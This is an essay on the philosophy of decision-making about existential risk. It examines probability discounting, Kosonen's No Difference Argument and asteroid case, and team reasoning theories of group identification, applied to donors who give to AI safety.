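# Group identification and assurance as conditions for reasoning as "we" about existential risk

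## One donor's chance and everyone's chance

An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but the usual definition, which Greaves and Tarsney give in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also includes a permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a desirable future. Asteroids, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are the standard examples. Some people donate money or devote their careers to reducing these risks. Hardly any of them can expect their own contribution to prevent a catastrophe, but together they may have a real chance of preventing one.

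Should a single donor or researcher be guided by their own chance or by the group's? Someone guided by the group's chance asks "what should we do?" and then does their share of the answer, which economists and philosophers call team reasoning. Team reasoning requires that the person identify with the group, and some theories also require good reason to believe that the others reason in the same way. The distinction matters little to a donor when both chances lead to the same decision, as they mostly do on the standard theory of rational choice.

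Under that theory, people should maximize expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives is therefore worth ten lives, and a tiny chance can be worth a great deal if the stakes are high enough. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use several estimates of the number of future people. Even on the most cautious, 100 trillion, lowering near-term extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives.

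Many people distrust this arithmetic because of a case known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to repay it, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The victim is nearly certain that this is a lie, but because there is still a small chance that it's true, paying has the higher expected value if the promised reward is large enough. If the victim still hesitates, the stranger can promise more.

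One response is probability discounting, the view that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Its defenders propose very different thresholds, some of which *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it is the chance that a man of 56 dies on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, a little less than the chance of fifty tails in a row, and thinks that other people may reasonably choose differently.

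### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen's question is whether a discounter may set existential risk aside. The catastrophes themselves are not improbable enough for that. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. A discounter does better with what she calls the No Difference Argument: the probability that one person makes a difference to whether a catastrophe occurs is so small that the person should ignore it. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she rates this the strongest of the three discounting arguments she considers. A high estimate of the danger does not answer it. As Thornley (2026) points out in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, what counts is the chance that a given person averts the disaster. (Thornley happens to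 think that this chance is high enough too.)

A donor's small chance of making a difference to AI safety is not the subject of the older argument that Elga (2023) attacks in *Against the no-difference argument*, though the name could suggest it. In that argument, a thousand people each turn up a "discomfort machine" by a step too small for its victim to notice, so each can claim that their step was guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off. A donor to AI safety has no guarantee either way, because the donation is very unlikely to make a difference but might make all the difference.

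Kosonen takes her example from Greaves and MacAskill, in which a philanthropist named Shivani has $10,000 to give away. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, she saves about 2.5 lives. If she gives it to AI safety, she lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe this century by about 1 in 10 billion. To apply discounting, Kosonen separates three possibilities: AI causes a catastrophe whatever Shivani does (probability about 0.001), there is no catastrophe whatever she does (about 0.999), or her gift averts one (about 1 in 10 billion). If Shivani's discounting threshold is higher than 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the third possibility. Her gift to AI safety then achieves nothing in the cases she still considers, so discounting favors the bednets. Without discounting, AI safety is far better, since a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 100 trillion future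 lives is worth 10,000 lives.

The figures come from two guesses by Greaves and MacAskill. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within the century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. The billion would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by 1% of 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000. Shivani's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the billion, so Kosonen credits her with a hundred-thousandth of the effect.

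Both guesses are deliberately conservative and date from around 2021. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% is far below the median answer of 5% in the 2018 survey of AI researchers that they cite. Using 5% instead multiplies both chances by fifty, to 1 in 200 million for Shivani and 1 in 2,000 for the billion dollars. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that AI safety workers, asked informally, gave much higher answers, such as 10%, 20% or 50% for extinction within a decade. The guess about money is even less certain. It comes from a time when the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus spent under $30 million a year on it, and a richer field would probably have fewer cheap opportunities left. The absolute numbers therefore deserve little weight, but the ratio between Shivani's chance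 and the group's is more reliable because it depends only on the sums of money.

A risk reduction of 1 in 10 billion for $10,000 and one of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion both come to 1 in 100 trillion per dollar. They match because Kosonen got the small figure by dividing the large one, which assumes that returns are proportional. (Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns more likely, in which case the early gifts do more than their share.) Someone who maximizes expected value sees the same investment at two sizes, whereas a discounter who uses Condorcet's threshold takes the $1 billion seriously but disregards each of the hundred thousand $10,000 gifts that make it up. A discounter who uses Buffon's threshold disregards even the $1 billion, unless the risk is well above 0.1%.

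Ordinary judgement seems to favour the discounter. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (2024), a working paper by Christoph Winter, Lucius Caviola and others, reports that people often consider collective action worthwhile but individual action not worthwhile, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits is the same. Yet whole professions take small individual contributions seriously. Gregory Lewis observes in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that buildings seldom collapse because a great many people take care over design, maintenance and inspection. Nobody ridicules inspectors for being thorough, even though each contribution has a very small marginal effect.

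The kind of discounting that the No Difference Argument needs also has formal faults. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% and Shivani ignores any difference in risk below a threshold of two percentage points. She can save two lives with bednets, cut the risk to 3%, or cut it to 4% and save one life. In pairwise comparisons, she prefers the cut to 3% over the bednets, because a two-point difference meets her threshold. She prefers the bednets over the mixed option, because she ignores the one-point difference and two lives beat one. She prefers the mixed option over the cut to 3%, because she again ignores one point and the mixed option saves a life. Her preferences therefore run in a circle. Kosonen shows that a version which compares each option with doing nothing avoids this circle but can rank one option above another that is at least as good in every event and better in some. Sorting the world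 by whether *Shivani* makes the difference raises a further worry. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that wanting to make a difference can diverge from wanting the world to be better, and that benevolence is fundamentally the second of these.

### The asteroid

Kosonen's more general reply is a thought experiment she calls Asteroid. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, and each (unrealistically) has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid. Using one requires a small sacrifice. If enough of them are used, one will very probably hit it.

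She gives no numbers, so suppose there are five million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. The chance that they all miss is (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000, or about 0.7%, so together they save the Earth more than 99 times in 100. But suppose each operator treats probabilities below Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 as zero. If nobody else fires, one operator's shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. If everybody else fires, the shot matters only when all the others miss, so the probability falls to about 1 in 150 million. Both probabilities are below the threshold, so the operator sees a certain cost and no benefit, and doesn't fire. If all the operators reason this way, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

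An operator who maximized expected value would fire, because even a 1 in 150 million chance of saving eight billion people is worth about 50 lives. Derek Parfit used the same kind of calculation to explain why voting can make sense even though one vote hardly ever decides an election. Someone who discounts small probabilities can't appeal to that explanation.

Parfit also supplied the name for the operators' predicament, the Each-We Dilemma. A theory faces one if there can be cases where each person does better in the theory's own terms but all of them together do worse. Such a dilemma can arise without the selfishness that drives the Prisoner's Dilemma. The operators all want the Earth to survive, and they all accept the same theory.

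Even people like that can get stuck, and *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* (Clark and Pummer, 2019) helps to explain why. Some Each-We Dilemmas are failures of coordination. Suppose two people can each do X or do nothing, and the result is worth 0 if both do nothing, 10 if both do X, and −10 if only one does X. If both are doing nothing, neither can improve the result by switching alone, but they can agree to do X together, and then neither has any reason to switch back. In a deeper kind of dilemma, agreement doesn't solve the problem, because the best joint result gives each person a reason to abandon it. Clark and Pummer argue that people cannot face this deeper kind if each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness and they all rank outcomes by it. If one person could improve on the best joint result by acting differently, the group could have achieved that improved result too, so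 the original result would not have been the best.

Asteroid is still a case of the deeper kind. When everyone is firing, each operator would still do better to stop, by the discounter's standard. The proof still holds because it concerns outcomes, not gambles, and the operators agree about outcomes. Their trouble comes from discounting, because each operator ignores the small chance that their own shot will help achieve the goal they share.

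### Counting the others in

Kosonen argues that a discounter can escape Each-We Dilemmas only by accepting a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. Under this principle, each person should consider what others are choosing and whether the group as a whole has more than a negligible chance of changing the outcome. On one reading she mentions, people might lower their thresholds until no Each-We Dilemma arises. On another, each person could reason as if they faced all the different people's choices one after another, and not discount when the total probability exceeds the threshold.

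On either reading, Shivani should stop ignoring her chance, provided that the group's chance of 1 in 100,000 (or whatever the true figure is) is large enough to count. Discounters who accept the principle therefore lose the No Difference Argument, while rejecting it leaves them with a theory under which the asteroid hits. This seems to me a strong case against using discounting to dismiss existential risk.

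It is a weaker case for the principle itself, because a reader may respond by giving up discounting and returning to expected value, where the collective has no special role.

A reader who commented on *Summary*, a short version of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a related doubt. A consequentialist compares the available options, and no single donor has the option of doing what all donors could do together, so the reader asked why the probability of that should matter. Kosonen's possible answers are that groups have reasons for action which bear on their members, that an act can help cause a result without making the difference to it, that people should follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best consequences, and that, on evidential decision theory, one person's choice is evidence of what similar people will choose.

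The principle does not require people to pay the mugger. Suppose that a million people meet the same mugger and each gives his story a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Their chances all depend on the same fact, whether the mugger has magical powers, so the probability that anyone receives the happy days is one in a million whether one person pays or all of them do. If the million chances were independent, the probability of at least one success would be about 63%. Kosonen accepts the corollary that people should not discount such chances if they are independent and there are enough of them.

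Donors to AI safety differ somewhat from both the operators and the mugger's victims because their chances are partly tied together. If the technical problem is hopeless, all the money fails at once. The estimate for the billion dollars already allows for this in principle, because it covers what the whole sum achieves. But this link between donors' chances means that nobody can work out the group's chance by counting donors. Kosonen allows that people may be unable to affect some existential risks even together, and for those the principle gives no reason to act.

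She leaves open whether it is enough that many others face the same sort of choice, or whether enough of them must also refrain from discounting. She also doesn't settle who the others are, and whether they include small children, animals, AI systems or intelligent aliens. If people define the group narrowly, they may end up in an Each-We Dilemma with whoever is outside it. She imagines many planets, each with its own approaching asteroid and one feeble defence. If each planet ignores the rest, all of them are lost, whereas at least one would probably have survived if they had all used their defences. If people define the group very broadly, they may hardly ever discount anything, and what they ought to do depends on choices made in distant galaxies.

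In the interview, her example of a "we" with a non-negligible chance is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then do it. In the thesis she suggests more generally that the people who count are those "on a collective endeavor" with oneself, citing the philosopher Christopher Kutz's remark that jointly acting groups consist of individuals who intend to contribute to a collective end. A donor in one country and a researcher in another may both intend to help humanity survive without knowing of each other, and it is not obvious whether their work is then one collective endeavour or two.

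## What team reasoning is and what it would justify

Whether two people's work is one endeavour or two may depend on how each decides what to do. A donor like Shivani normally takes everyone else's behaviour as given and looks for the gift that would add the most good. A team reasoner starts with the group instead. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that a person team reasons if she finds the best combination of actions for everyone on her team and then does her own part. Bacharach and another economist, Robert Sugden, developed the theory separately. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, traces it to certain games that have a sensible solution, which many people choose but standard game theory can neither explain nor predict.

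### A game with an obvious answer

In a Hi-Lo game, two players each choose high or low without consulting each other. In Gold's version, they get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone chooses high. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, report an experiment in which 56 students faced two such games. The ratio of the high payoff to the low payoff was 10 to 1 in one game and only 10 to 9 in the other. In each game, 54 students chose high.

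Standard game theory has trouble explaining why. It assumes that each player maximizes their own expected payoff, given their beliefs about the other player, and knows that the other does the same. The best reply is to match the other player's choice, so the first player has to predict what the second will choose. That depends on what the second expects the first to do, which depends on what the second thinks the first expects, and so on. Nothing in this regress favours high. Both (high, high) and (low, low) are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. Both players prefer (high, high), but each controls only their own choice.

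A player could break the regress by guessing that the other picks at random, which gives high an expected payoff of 1 and low only 0.5. But the guess doesn't follow from anything the players know about each other, and it is an odd thing to believe about a rational opponent. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain behaviour in such a simple game by assuming imperfect rationality.

### Reasoning as a member of a group

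In place of "What should I do?", Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, start from "What should we do?" and write out the reasoning that answers it. They call the group S. A profile lists one action for each member of S, and a function U gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the group's objective. For an individual member, simple team reasoning has four premises:

1. I belong to S.
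2. Every member of S identifies with S, and this is common knowledge in S.
3. Every member of S wants U to be as high as possible, and this is common knowledge in S.
4. Profile A gives a higher U than any other profile, and this is common knowledge in S.

The member concludes: I should do my part in A.

To identify with S is to conceive of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. A fact is common knowledge in S if it is true, every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. The higher levels of knowledge matter because two Hi-Lo players who both identify with the pair may still have to guess. If one doubts whether the other knows that they both identify with the pair, she may worry that the other, being unsure of her, will guess, and then she has to guess too. Gold and Sugden illustrate common knowledge with an open meeting at which someone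 announces each premise and everyone present accepts it.

In Hi-Lo, the natural choice for U is the players' shared payoff. (High, high) gives 2, more than any other pair, so each player concludes that she should choose high. She does not first predict the other's choice and then look for the best reply to it. In Gold's term, team reasoning "de-conditionalizes" the players' choices.

Individual reasoning and team reasoning can lead to the same behaviour. A player who chooses high because she guesses that the other player picks at random is still reasoning as an individual. Likewise, a thousand gifts to the same cause do not show that the donors are team reasoners.

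### Why a shared goal is not enough

People who give to AI safety largely want the same thing, but an example that Gold and Sugden build from the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that they need more unity than a shared goal provides. In that game, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table shows their payoffs in this example and the average of the two.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Average |
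|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A player who cares only about her own payoff does better by defecting whatever the other does. She gets 10 instead of 8 if the other cooperates, and 6 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 6 each, although they could have had 8 each by cooperating. Yet typically 40 to 50 percent of people cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money.

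Many economists would say that these people aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game theorist Ken Binmore called the idea that rational players could cooperate in one "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the numbers measure everything a player wants to achieve, a rational player must defect. On this view, when real people cooperate, they must want something the numbers leave out, such as the other player's welfare or a fair division. In this strategy, which Gold and Sugden call payoff transformation, the theorist changes the numbers but still treats the individual as the one who chooses.

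Now suppose both players are perfect altruists, so each wants only to maximize the average payoff. If the other cooperates, cooperating gives an average of 8 and defecting gives 5. If the other defects, cooperating gives 5 and defecting gives 6. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a variant of Hi-Lo, in which mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium. An altruist who thinks the other has less than a one-in-four chance of cooperating should defect, because defecting then gives the two of them a higher expected average.

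Other social motives don't help with Hi-Lo either. A dislike of inequality changes nothing, because the two players always receive equal payoffs. A wish to repay kindness doesn't rule out both choosing low, since each is then already doing as much for the other as she can, given the other's choice.

According to Gold and Sugden, the altruists need an agency transformation, in which each comes to see the pair as the agent making the choice. Payoffs change too, because U now measures the pair's success, but that is only part of the change. If U is the average of the players' payoffs, (cooperate, cooperate) is the best profile, and each player does her part in it.

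Like the altruists, donors with a common cause have already made the payoff transformation, so team reasoning would not give them a better motive. It could still help if they need to settle on one of several joint actions, as in Clark and Pummer's two-person example, where both must do X for either to do any good.

### The argument for following the group's chance

Applied to existential risk, the case for team reasoning has four premises:

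1. A team reasoner evaluates profiles, which cover what everyone in the group does.
2. The probability that matters for a profile is the chance that everyone's actions together succeed.
3. A person may reason in this way only under certain conditions, chiefly that she identifies with the group and, on some theories, has assurance that the others reason likewise.
4. The people who work on existential risk, or give money to reduce it, meet these conditions.

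If all four are true, a donor in that community may be guided by the group's chance rather than their own. On Kosonen's figures, the group's chance is 1 in 100,000, while Shivani's own is 1 in 10 billion.

The claim that team reasoners evaluate profiles is true by definition, but it has little content until someone specifies U. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) points out that for any Pareto optimal profile there is some U that would justify playing it. If U counts only humanity's chance of survival, the best profile puts every available dollar into reducing the risk. If U counts everyone's welfare, the best profile may include spending on bednets.

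Theorists disagree about what U should be. Bacharach and many others use something like the members' average payoff, which can require one member to accept a loss so that the others gain. Sugden has proposed treating team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so that nobody would do it if it left her worse off. That does not easily fit a donor who spends her savings on people who do not yet exist, unless her own payoff already includes their welfare. An impartial measure of how well things go for everyone suits these donors better, and the examples below assume one.

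A donor can easily misuse the claim about the group's probability by comparing the group's chance of averting a catastrophe with her own $10,000 instead of the group's $1 billion. At 2.5 lives per $10,000, the $1 billion behind Kosonen's figure would save about 250,000 lives if it went to bednets. If only the eight billion people alive today count, spending it on AI safety would save 80,000 lives in expectation, so the group should buy bednets, even though its chance of averting a catastrophe is a hundred thousand times larger than Shivani's. Shivani would reach the same answer alone, because her $10,000 would save 0.8 lives in expectation through AI safety and 2.5 through bednets. If future people count as well, AI safety is the better choice for both the group and Shivani.

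Dividing the group's benefit among its members doesn't fix the comparison. Philosophy Now retells a case of Parfit's in which a hundred miners need rescuing and it takes the weight of four people on a platform to raise the lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten lives alone. If she credits herself with an equal share of the hundred, she will join the others on the platform, because her share is twenty lives rather than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, and the ten people she could have saved die.

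Team reasoning gets this case right because it compares whole profiles. With all five on the platform the group saves 100 people, and with four there and one elsewhere it saves 110, so her part in the best profile is to leave. Under the best plan for a well-funded cause, some supporters may likewise give to something else, or do nothing for the cause. If any of the five could have saved the ten, five profiles would tie for best and the schema would have no unique A. Gold and Sugden don't say what team reasoners should do about ties, which are bound to be common among thousands of interchangeable donors.

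### Where team reasoning changes the decision

Someone who maximizes expected value often does not need team reasoning. When returns are proportional, as in Shivani's case, the best use of the group's money is also the best use of each member's money. Clark and Pummer also argue that people who share U cannot improve on the best profile by abandoning their parts in it.

The two ways of reasoning can lead to different choices when success needs a minimum number of contributors. Suppose that ten donors with $10,000 each are considering a research institute that will open only if all ten contribute. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but if even one donor doesn't contribute, the others lose their money and save no one. Each could save 2.5 lives with bednets instead. All ten giving to the institute would save 50 lives and all ten buying bednets would save 25, so the donors are in a ten-player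 Hi-Lo game. A donor who reasons alone should support the institute only if there is more than a 5% chance that all nine of the others will. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to give, each must be at least 72% likely to do so. Team reasoners who satisfy the schema compare the 50 lives with the 25 and give to the institute.

In practice the ten could get the same result by signing a pledge under which nobody pays unless everybody does. Team reasoning matters more when contributors can't make an agreement or don't know who the others are.

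Team reasoning also matters to people who discount small probabilities, and for them a pledge can't replace it. In Kosonen's asteroid case, any one of the five million operators who had promised to fire would still see a drawback and no benefit in keeping the promise. Reasoning as a team, however, the operators would consider a combination of actions that almost certainly saves the Earth.

Even a team can fail to find a best profile if it ignores small probabilities when comparing profiles two at a time. It will prefer 4,999,999 shots to five million, because the last shot has a small downside and raises the chance of success by only about 1 in 150 million, which the team ignores. It will then prefer 4,999,998 shots to 4,999,999, and so on down to none, because no single shot raises the chance by more than one in a million. But it also prefers five million shots to none. These preferences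 are circular, so no profile is best and the schema's fourth premise fails.

The team can avoid the circle by comparing each profile with doing nothing and ignoring a profile's benefit only when its whole chance of success is negligible. Each extra shot then counts in full because it adds to a total chance far above the threshold, and five million shots is the best option as long as the burden of each shot is outweighed by the roughly 50 lives it saves in expectation. On this approach, the team uses the group's chance of success to decide whether members may discount, and then uses ordinary expected value to decide how many of them should contribute.

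### Options that nobody has

A reader's doubt about Kosonen's principle also applies to evaluating profiles. A critic who ranks only an individual's options will call reasoning from the best profile a kind of wishful thinking, since Shivani can't make the other donors give.

A team reasoner can answer that the schema ends with an action available to her, her own part in A, and that the profile only serves to identify that action. She can add that a player who follows the critic's rule and ranks only her own options can't choose high in Hi-Lo without a prediction about the other player, which the other player's rationality doesn't supply. The strength of this objection depends on how sure one is that high is the only rational choice. Someone who thinks players choose high on a sensible hunch about each other can keep the critic's rule with little difficulty.

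Gold and Sugden also argue that the objection takes for granted who the agent is. "I must choose left or right, and I want the result of left more" is a valid way to reach "I should choose left", and they see the same form in "we must choose one of these four pairs, and we want the result of this one most". If the pattern is valid for an individual, they see no reason to reject it for a group unless group agency is incoherent. Perhaps it is incoherent, since wanting and choosing are mental states and only individuals have minds. Gold and Sugden reply that the schema translates "we should choose A" into terms that apply to individuals, who each know certain things and each conclude "I should do my part". Two strangers pushing a car can reason like that without forming a group mind. The New Statesman (2020) makes a similar point about friends, cricket teams and countries. A person consists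 of cells, but her choices do not consist of choices by her cells, so having parts does not prevent a group from asking what to do.

These replies show that team reasoning is coherent, but they don't make it safe. A player who chooses high while the other chooses low gets nothing, and a donor who gives to the institute when someone else holds back has wasted 2.5 lives' worth of bednets. The schema's common knowledge premises guard against this. When they hold and everyone acts on them, the others do their parts, and doing one's own part is usually the best option by the critic's standard too. The exception is the discounter, who ignores small probabilities and will say that one more shot achieves nothing even if every other operator fires. A team reasoner will still say that the shot belongs to the best plan. They disagree about whose chance to discount, and facts about the other operators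 won't settle that.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought the critic could at least have a reason to become a team reasoner. On her view, people should ask which possible unit of agency would best realize their goals, and a person can see that her group could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. This ought to appeal to donors, who care more about humanity's survival than about who secures it. But *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) argues that Hurley fails to show that people need to become team members to gain the advantages of coordination in Hi-Lo, and the ten donors with their pledge are an example. Gold's more general worry is that if both individuals and groups can be agents, it isn't clear why the individual's goals should decide between them. Bacharach and Sugden both hold that every goal is the goal of some agent, which leaves no neutral standpoint from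 which to choose between "I" and "we".

Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that a person who identifies with a group can rationally do her part in the outcome that is best for all its members. They also argue that attempts to show that it is rational to identify with a group face problems that probably can't be overcome. A donor who already thinks of the people working on existential risk as "us" therefore has an answer to the critic, but a donor who doesn't has not yet been given a compelling reason to start.

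## What it is to identify with a group

A donor can think of the people working on existential risk as "us" in several ways, but only identification in Gold and Sugden's sense matters for team reasoning. She identifies with the group in this sense when she sees it as a single agent, or unit of agency, with a single objective. The definition concerns how she sees the decision she faces, so she doesn't need to like the other members or to have joined anything.

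Gold splits group identification into two parts. She calls seeing the group as an agent "entification" and, strictly speaking, keeps "identification" for seeing oneself as part of that agent. The two don't always occur together. A small shareholder may think of a company as an agent that wants to enter a new market without thinking of herself as one of the people making that choice. A donor might follow news of what the big AI safety funders are supporting in the same way. Left-handed people, by contrast, know that they belong to a group but hardly think of left-handers as an agent that makes decisions. Team reasoning needs both parts, and Gold mostly uses "identification" to mean the two together.

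The definition also fits someone who acts alone. Gold and Sugden observe that identifying with a group whose only member is oneself just means viewing oneself as an agent. So a person who asks "what should I do?" has also settled on a unit of agency, though she probably hasn't noticed.

### Goals, sympathies and labels

Gold and Sugden's example of two altruists who both want only the highest average payoff shows that people can share a goal completely and still reason separately. Similarly, two laboratories working on a vaccine for the same epidemic both want the epidemic to end, but each may treat the other's plans as a fact to plan around, like the price of glass vials, instead of asking how the two of them should divide the work.

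A person can also care about a group's welfare without identifying with the group. Someone who left her village forty years ago may pay for the school's new roof because she wants the villagers to do well, and still think of them as "they" rather than "we". Bacharach used "benefactor" for a person who takes on a team's goal but still decides as an individual, as Gold explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014). The ten donors who could have opened a research institute are benefactors if each buys bednets only because the others do.

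A group's label is even easier to acquire. A man may call himself an effective altruist and go to all the conferences, yet decide every gift by asking what his own money will change. *Agency and Identity in the Collective Self* (Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues, 2021) marks this difference with pronouns, separating collective agency ("We") from collective identity ("Us"), just as "I" is separated from "Me" for a single person.

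Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, similarly distinguish putting oneself in a category, sympathizing with a group, and viewing a choice from the group's perspective. They add that people can take a group's perspective without serving its interests, because they may be trying to do what they morally ought to do together. This fits donors to AI safety, who are presumably not trying to benefit themselves as a group.

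Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how firmly someone who identifies with a group must hold its goal. For Bacharach, she adopts the goal as her own and will do what is best for the group even if some members don't team reason. For Sugden, she acknowledges it as the group's goal and is ready to do her part, but she need not want to pursue it if the others don't reciprocate. Most donors to AI safety want humanity to survive whether or not anyone reciprocates, so they already have the goal in Bacharach's stronger sense, but they may not think of themselves as part of a "we".

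### From noticing to acting

A fact guides a person's decision only if she notices it, thinks it is relevant to the choice, and acts on it. Gold illustrates these steps with a shopper buying fruit. A supermarket may label its oranges with their country of origin, but many shoppers never notice the label. Shoppers may also notice a feature, such as an orange's position in the crate, and disregard it as irrelevant. In the 1980s, many people thought it mattered whether an orange came from South Africa. Even a shopper who thought so might put a South African orange in her basket, by mistake, through weakness of will, or because she decided not to act on that reason.

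A team reasoner goes through the same steps. She has to notice that she and some other people could act together, take the group's goal as a reason that bears on her choice, and then act on that reason. Gold places identification at the second step.

Shivani could stop at any of these points. She might never think about other donors. She might consider them only because they may have already funded the best opportunities. Or she might think of the donors as "us", work out that the best plan for them assigns her $10,000 to some dull but necessary project, and then give the money to something more exciting. In this last case she has identified with the group but hasn't done her part.

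Bacharach mostly assumed that anyone who identifies with a group will team reason, but Gold points to a footnote in which he multiplies the probability that someone identifies by a separate probability that someone who identifies will team reason. If 60% of a group's members identify with it and half of those team reason, only 30% of the members are team reasoners. A count of people who feel part of a community would therefore overstate how many reason as part of it.

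The steps can also reinforce one another. Shoppers who have resolved to avoid certain suppliers are more likely to look for the label, and a donor who is used to thinking as "we" is probably quicker to notice a chance to act jointly. She needn't be aware of this. Bacharach thought people often can't name the principles behind their own conclusions, even when the principles are sound.

### How people come to identify

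In Bacharach's theory, people come to identify with a group without deliberating about whether to do so. He used the word "frame" for the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation. If her frame doesn't contain the concept "we", she can't ask what we should do. If she does think about a certain group, a psychological process he called affiliation may lead her to think of it as "us".

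He expected some situations to set this process off more reliably than others, and he thought the most important feature was *strong interdependence*. Roughly, a game has this feature if one of its Nash equilibria is worse for every player than some other outcome they could reach. In Hi-Lo, that equilibrium is both players choosing low, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is mutual defection. On this hypothesis, players tend to start thinking as "we" when they see that they could escape a bad equilibrium together.

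The Prisoner's Dilemma also works against this because a player who expects the other to cooperate can double-cross her by defecting. A player struck by that possibility will see the other as an opponent, not a partner. Bacharach compared the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Nobody gains by double-crossing in Hi-Lo, so he expected that game to prompt the we-frame more reliably.

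By this test, donors' situations differ. The ten donors considering the institute have strong interdependence, and they have no motive to double-cross one another because they share a goal. If Shivani maximizes expected value and returns are proportional, she and the other donors have no bad equilibrium to escape, so they lack this prompt for thinking as "we". The asteroid operators who ignore small probabilities resemble the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each needs the others to fire but sees a small gain in holding back.

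Blomberg and Petersson find Bacharach's hypothesis plausible but know of no experiment that has tested it. Hindriks (2012), in *Team reasoning and group identification*, rejects it based on research in social psychology, and argues that people identify with a group when a social category they belong to becomes salient. He takes Bacharach to mean that a perceived conflict between individual and collective interests triggers identification. That fits the Prisoner's Dilemma better than Hi-Lo, which involves no such conflict, so his criticism may not apply to all of Bacharach's idea.

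If Hindriks is right, labels matter more than they seemed to. Calling oneself an effective altruist is still not the same as identifying with effective altruists, but having the category in mind when making a decision could help bring identification about. A donor who thinks of herself mainly as a parent or a taxpayer when deciding on a gift could be less likely to identify with effective altruists.

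People may also waver in identifying with a group. In Bacharach's account, the features of a situation compete for a player's attention, and their relative salience determines whether the player identifies. The economist Alessandra Smerilli extended the theory, starting from the thought of being double-crossed. As Gold describes it, a player compares what individual reasoning and team reasoning recommend, and chooses between them by considering who would have reason to deviate from an equilibrium. Deliberation therefore has a role that it lacks in Bacharach's account. In later work, Smerilli writes of "vacillation" between frames.

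A person can waver without distrusting the others in the group. Blomberg and Petersson take a case from the philosopher Alexander Dietz, in which two people are about to save two strangers when one of the rescuers learns that his own child is in danger and that he can't save both the child and the strangers. He is ready to go on with the rescue whenever he considers what the two of them ought to do, but he turns back whenever he remembers what he himself ought to do. A researcher who has moved into AI safety but could do more for her family in a better-paid job might waver in a similar way for years.

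Sugden, in contrast, treats identification as a choice, which a person can make only if she has some confidence that the other members also see themselves as members. That confidence might come from their public commitments or from long experience of how people behave. Hindriks objects that trust comes from common knowledge that people belong to the same group, not from evidence of their behaviour. Sugden also holds that, after identifying with the group, a person still has to decide whether she wants to endorse team reasoning as a way of thinking, and she might decline even if she has every confidence in the others.

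The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from what people openly do together. According to Smith's *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, she explains acting together by joint commitment. When one person asks "Would you like to dance?" and the other accepts, both understand that they now form what Gilbert calls a plural subject for the dance. Each has taken on an obligation by making the commitment. Gilbert intends this as a point about what a commitment is, not as a moral claim.

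Gold and Sugden think that their schema for team reasoning is compatible with her approach if "identifying" means a conscious and public act of commitment. But then the dancer keeps dancing because she has committed herself, whereas Bacharach's team reasoner does her part because it belongs to the plan that best achieves the team's goal. The two accounts may be closer in practice than they look, because Bacharach used the same invitation to dance in notes for a chapter he died before writing, and regarded it as something one person says to influence another's frame.

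The three accounts still disagree about people who have never met. Suppose a programmer reads about the risks from AI and starts giving away a tenth of her income, without knowing anyone else who does. On Bacharach's account, she identifies with the other donors as soon as she sees them and herself as a single agent. On Sugden's, she also needs some confidence that they see themselves that way, which she might get from what they write. On Gilbert's, she belongs to no plural subject with them, however strong her feelings, because they have exchanged no commitments.

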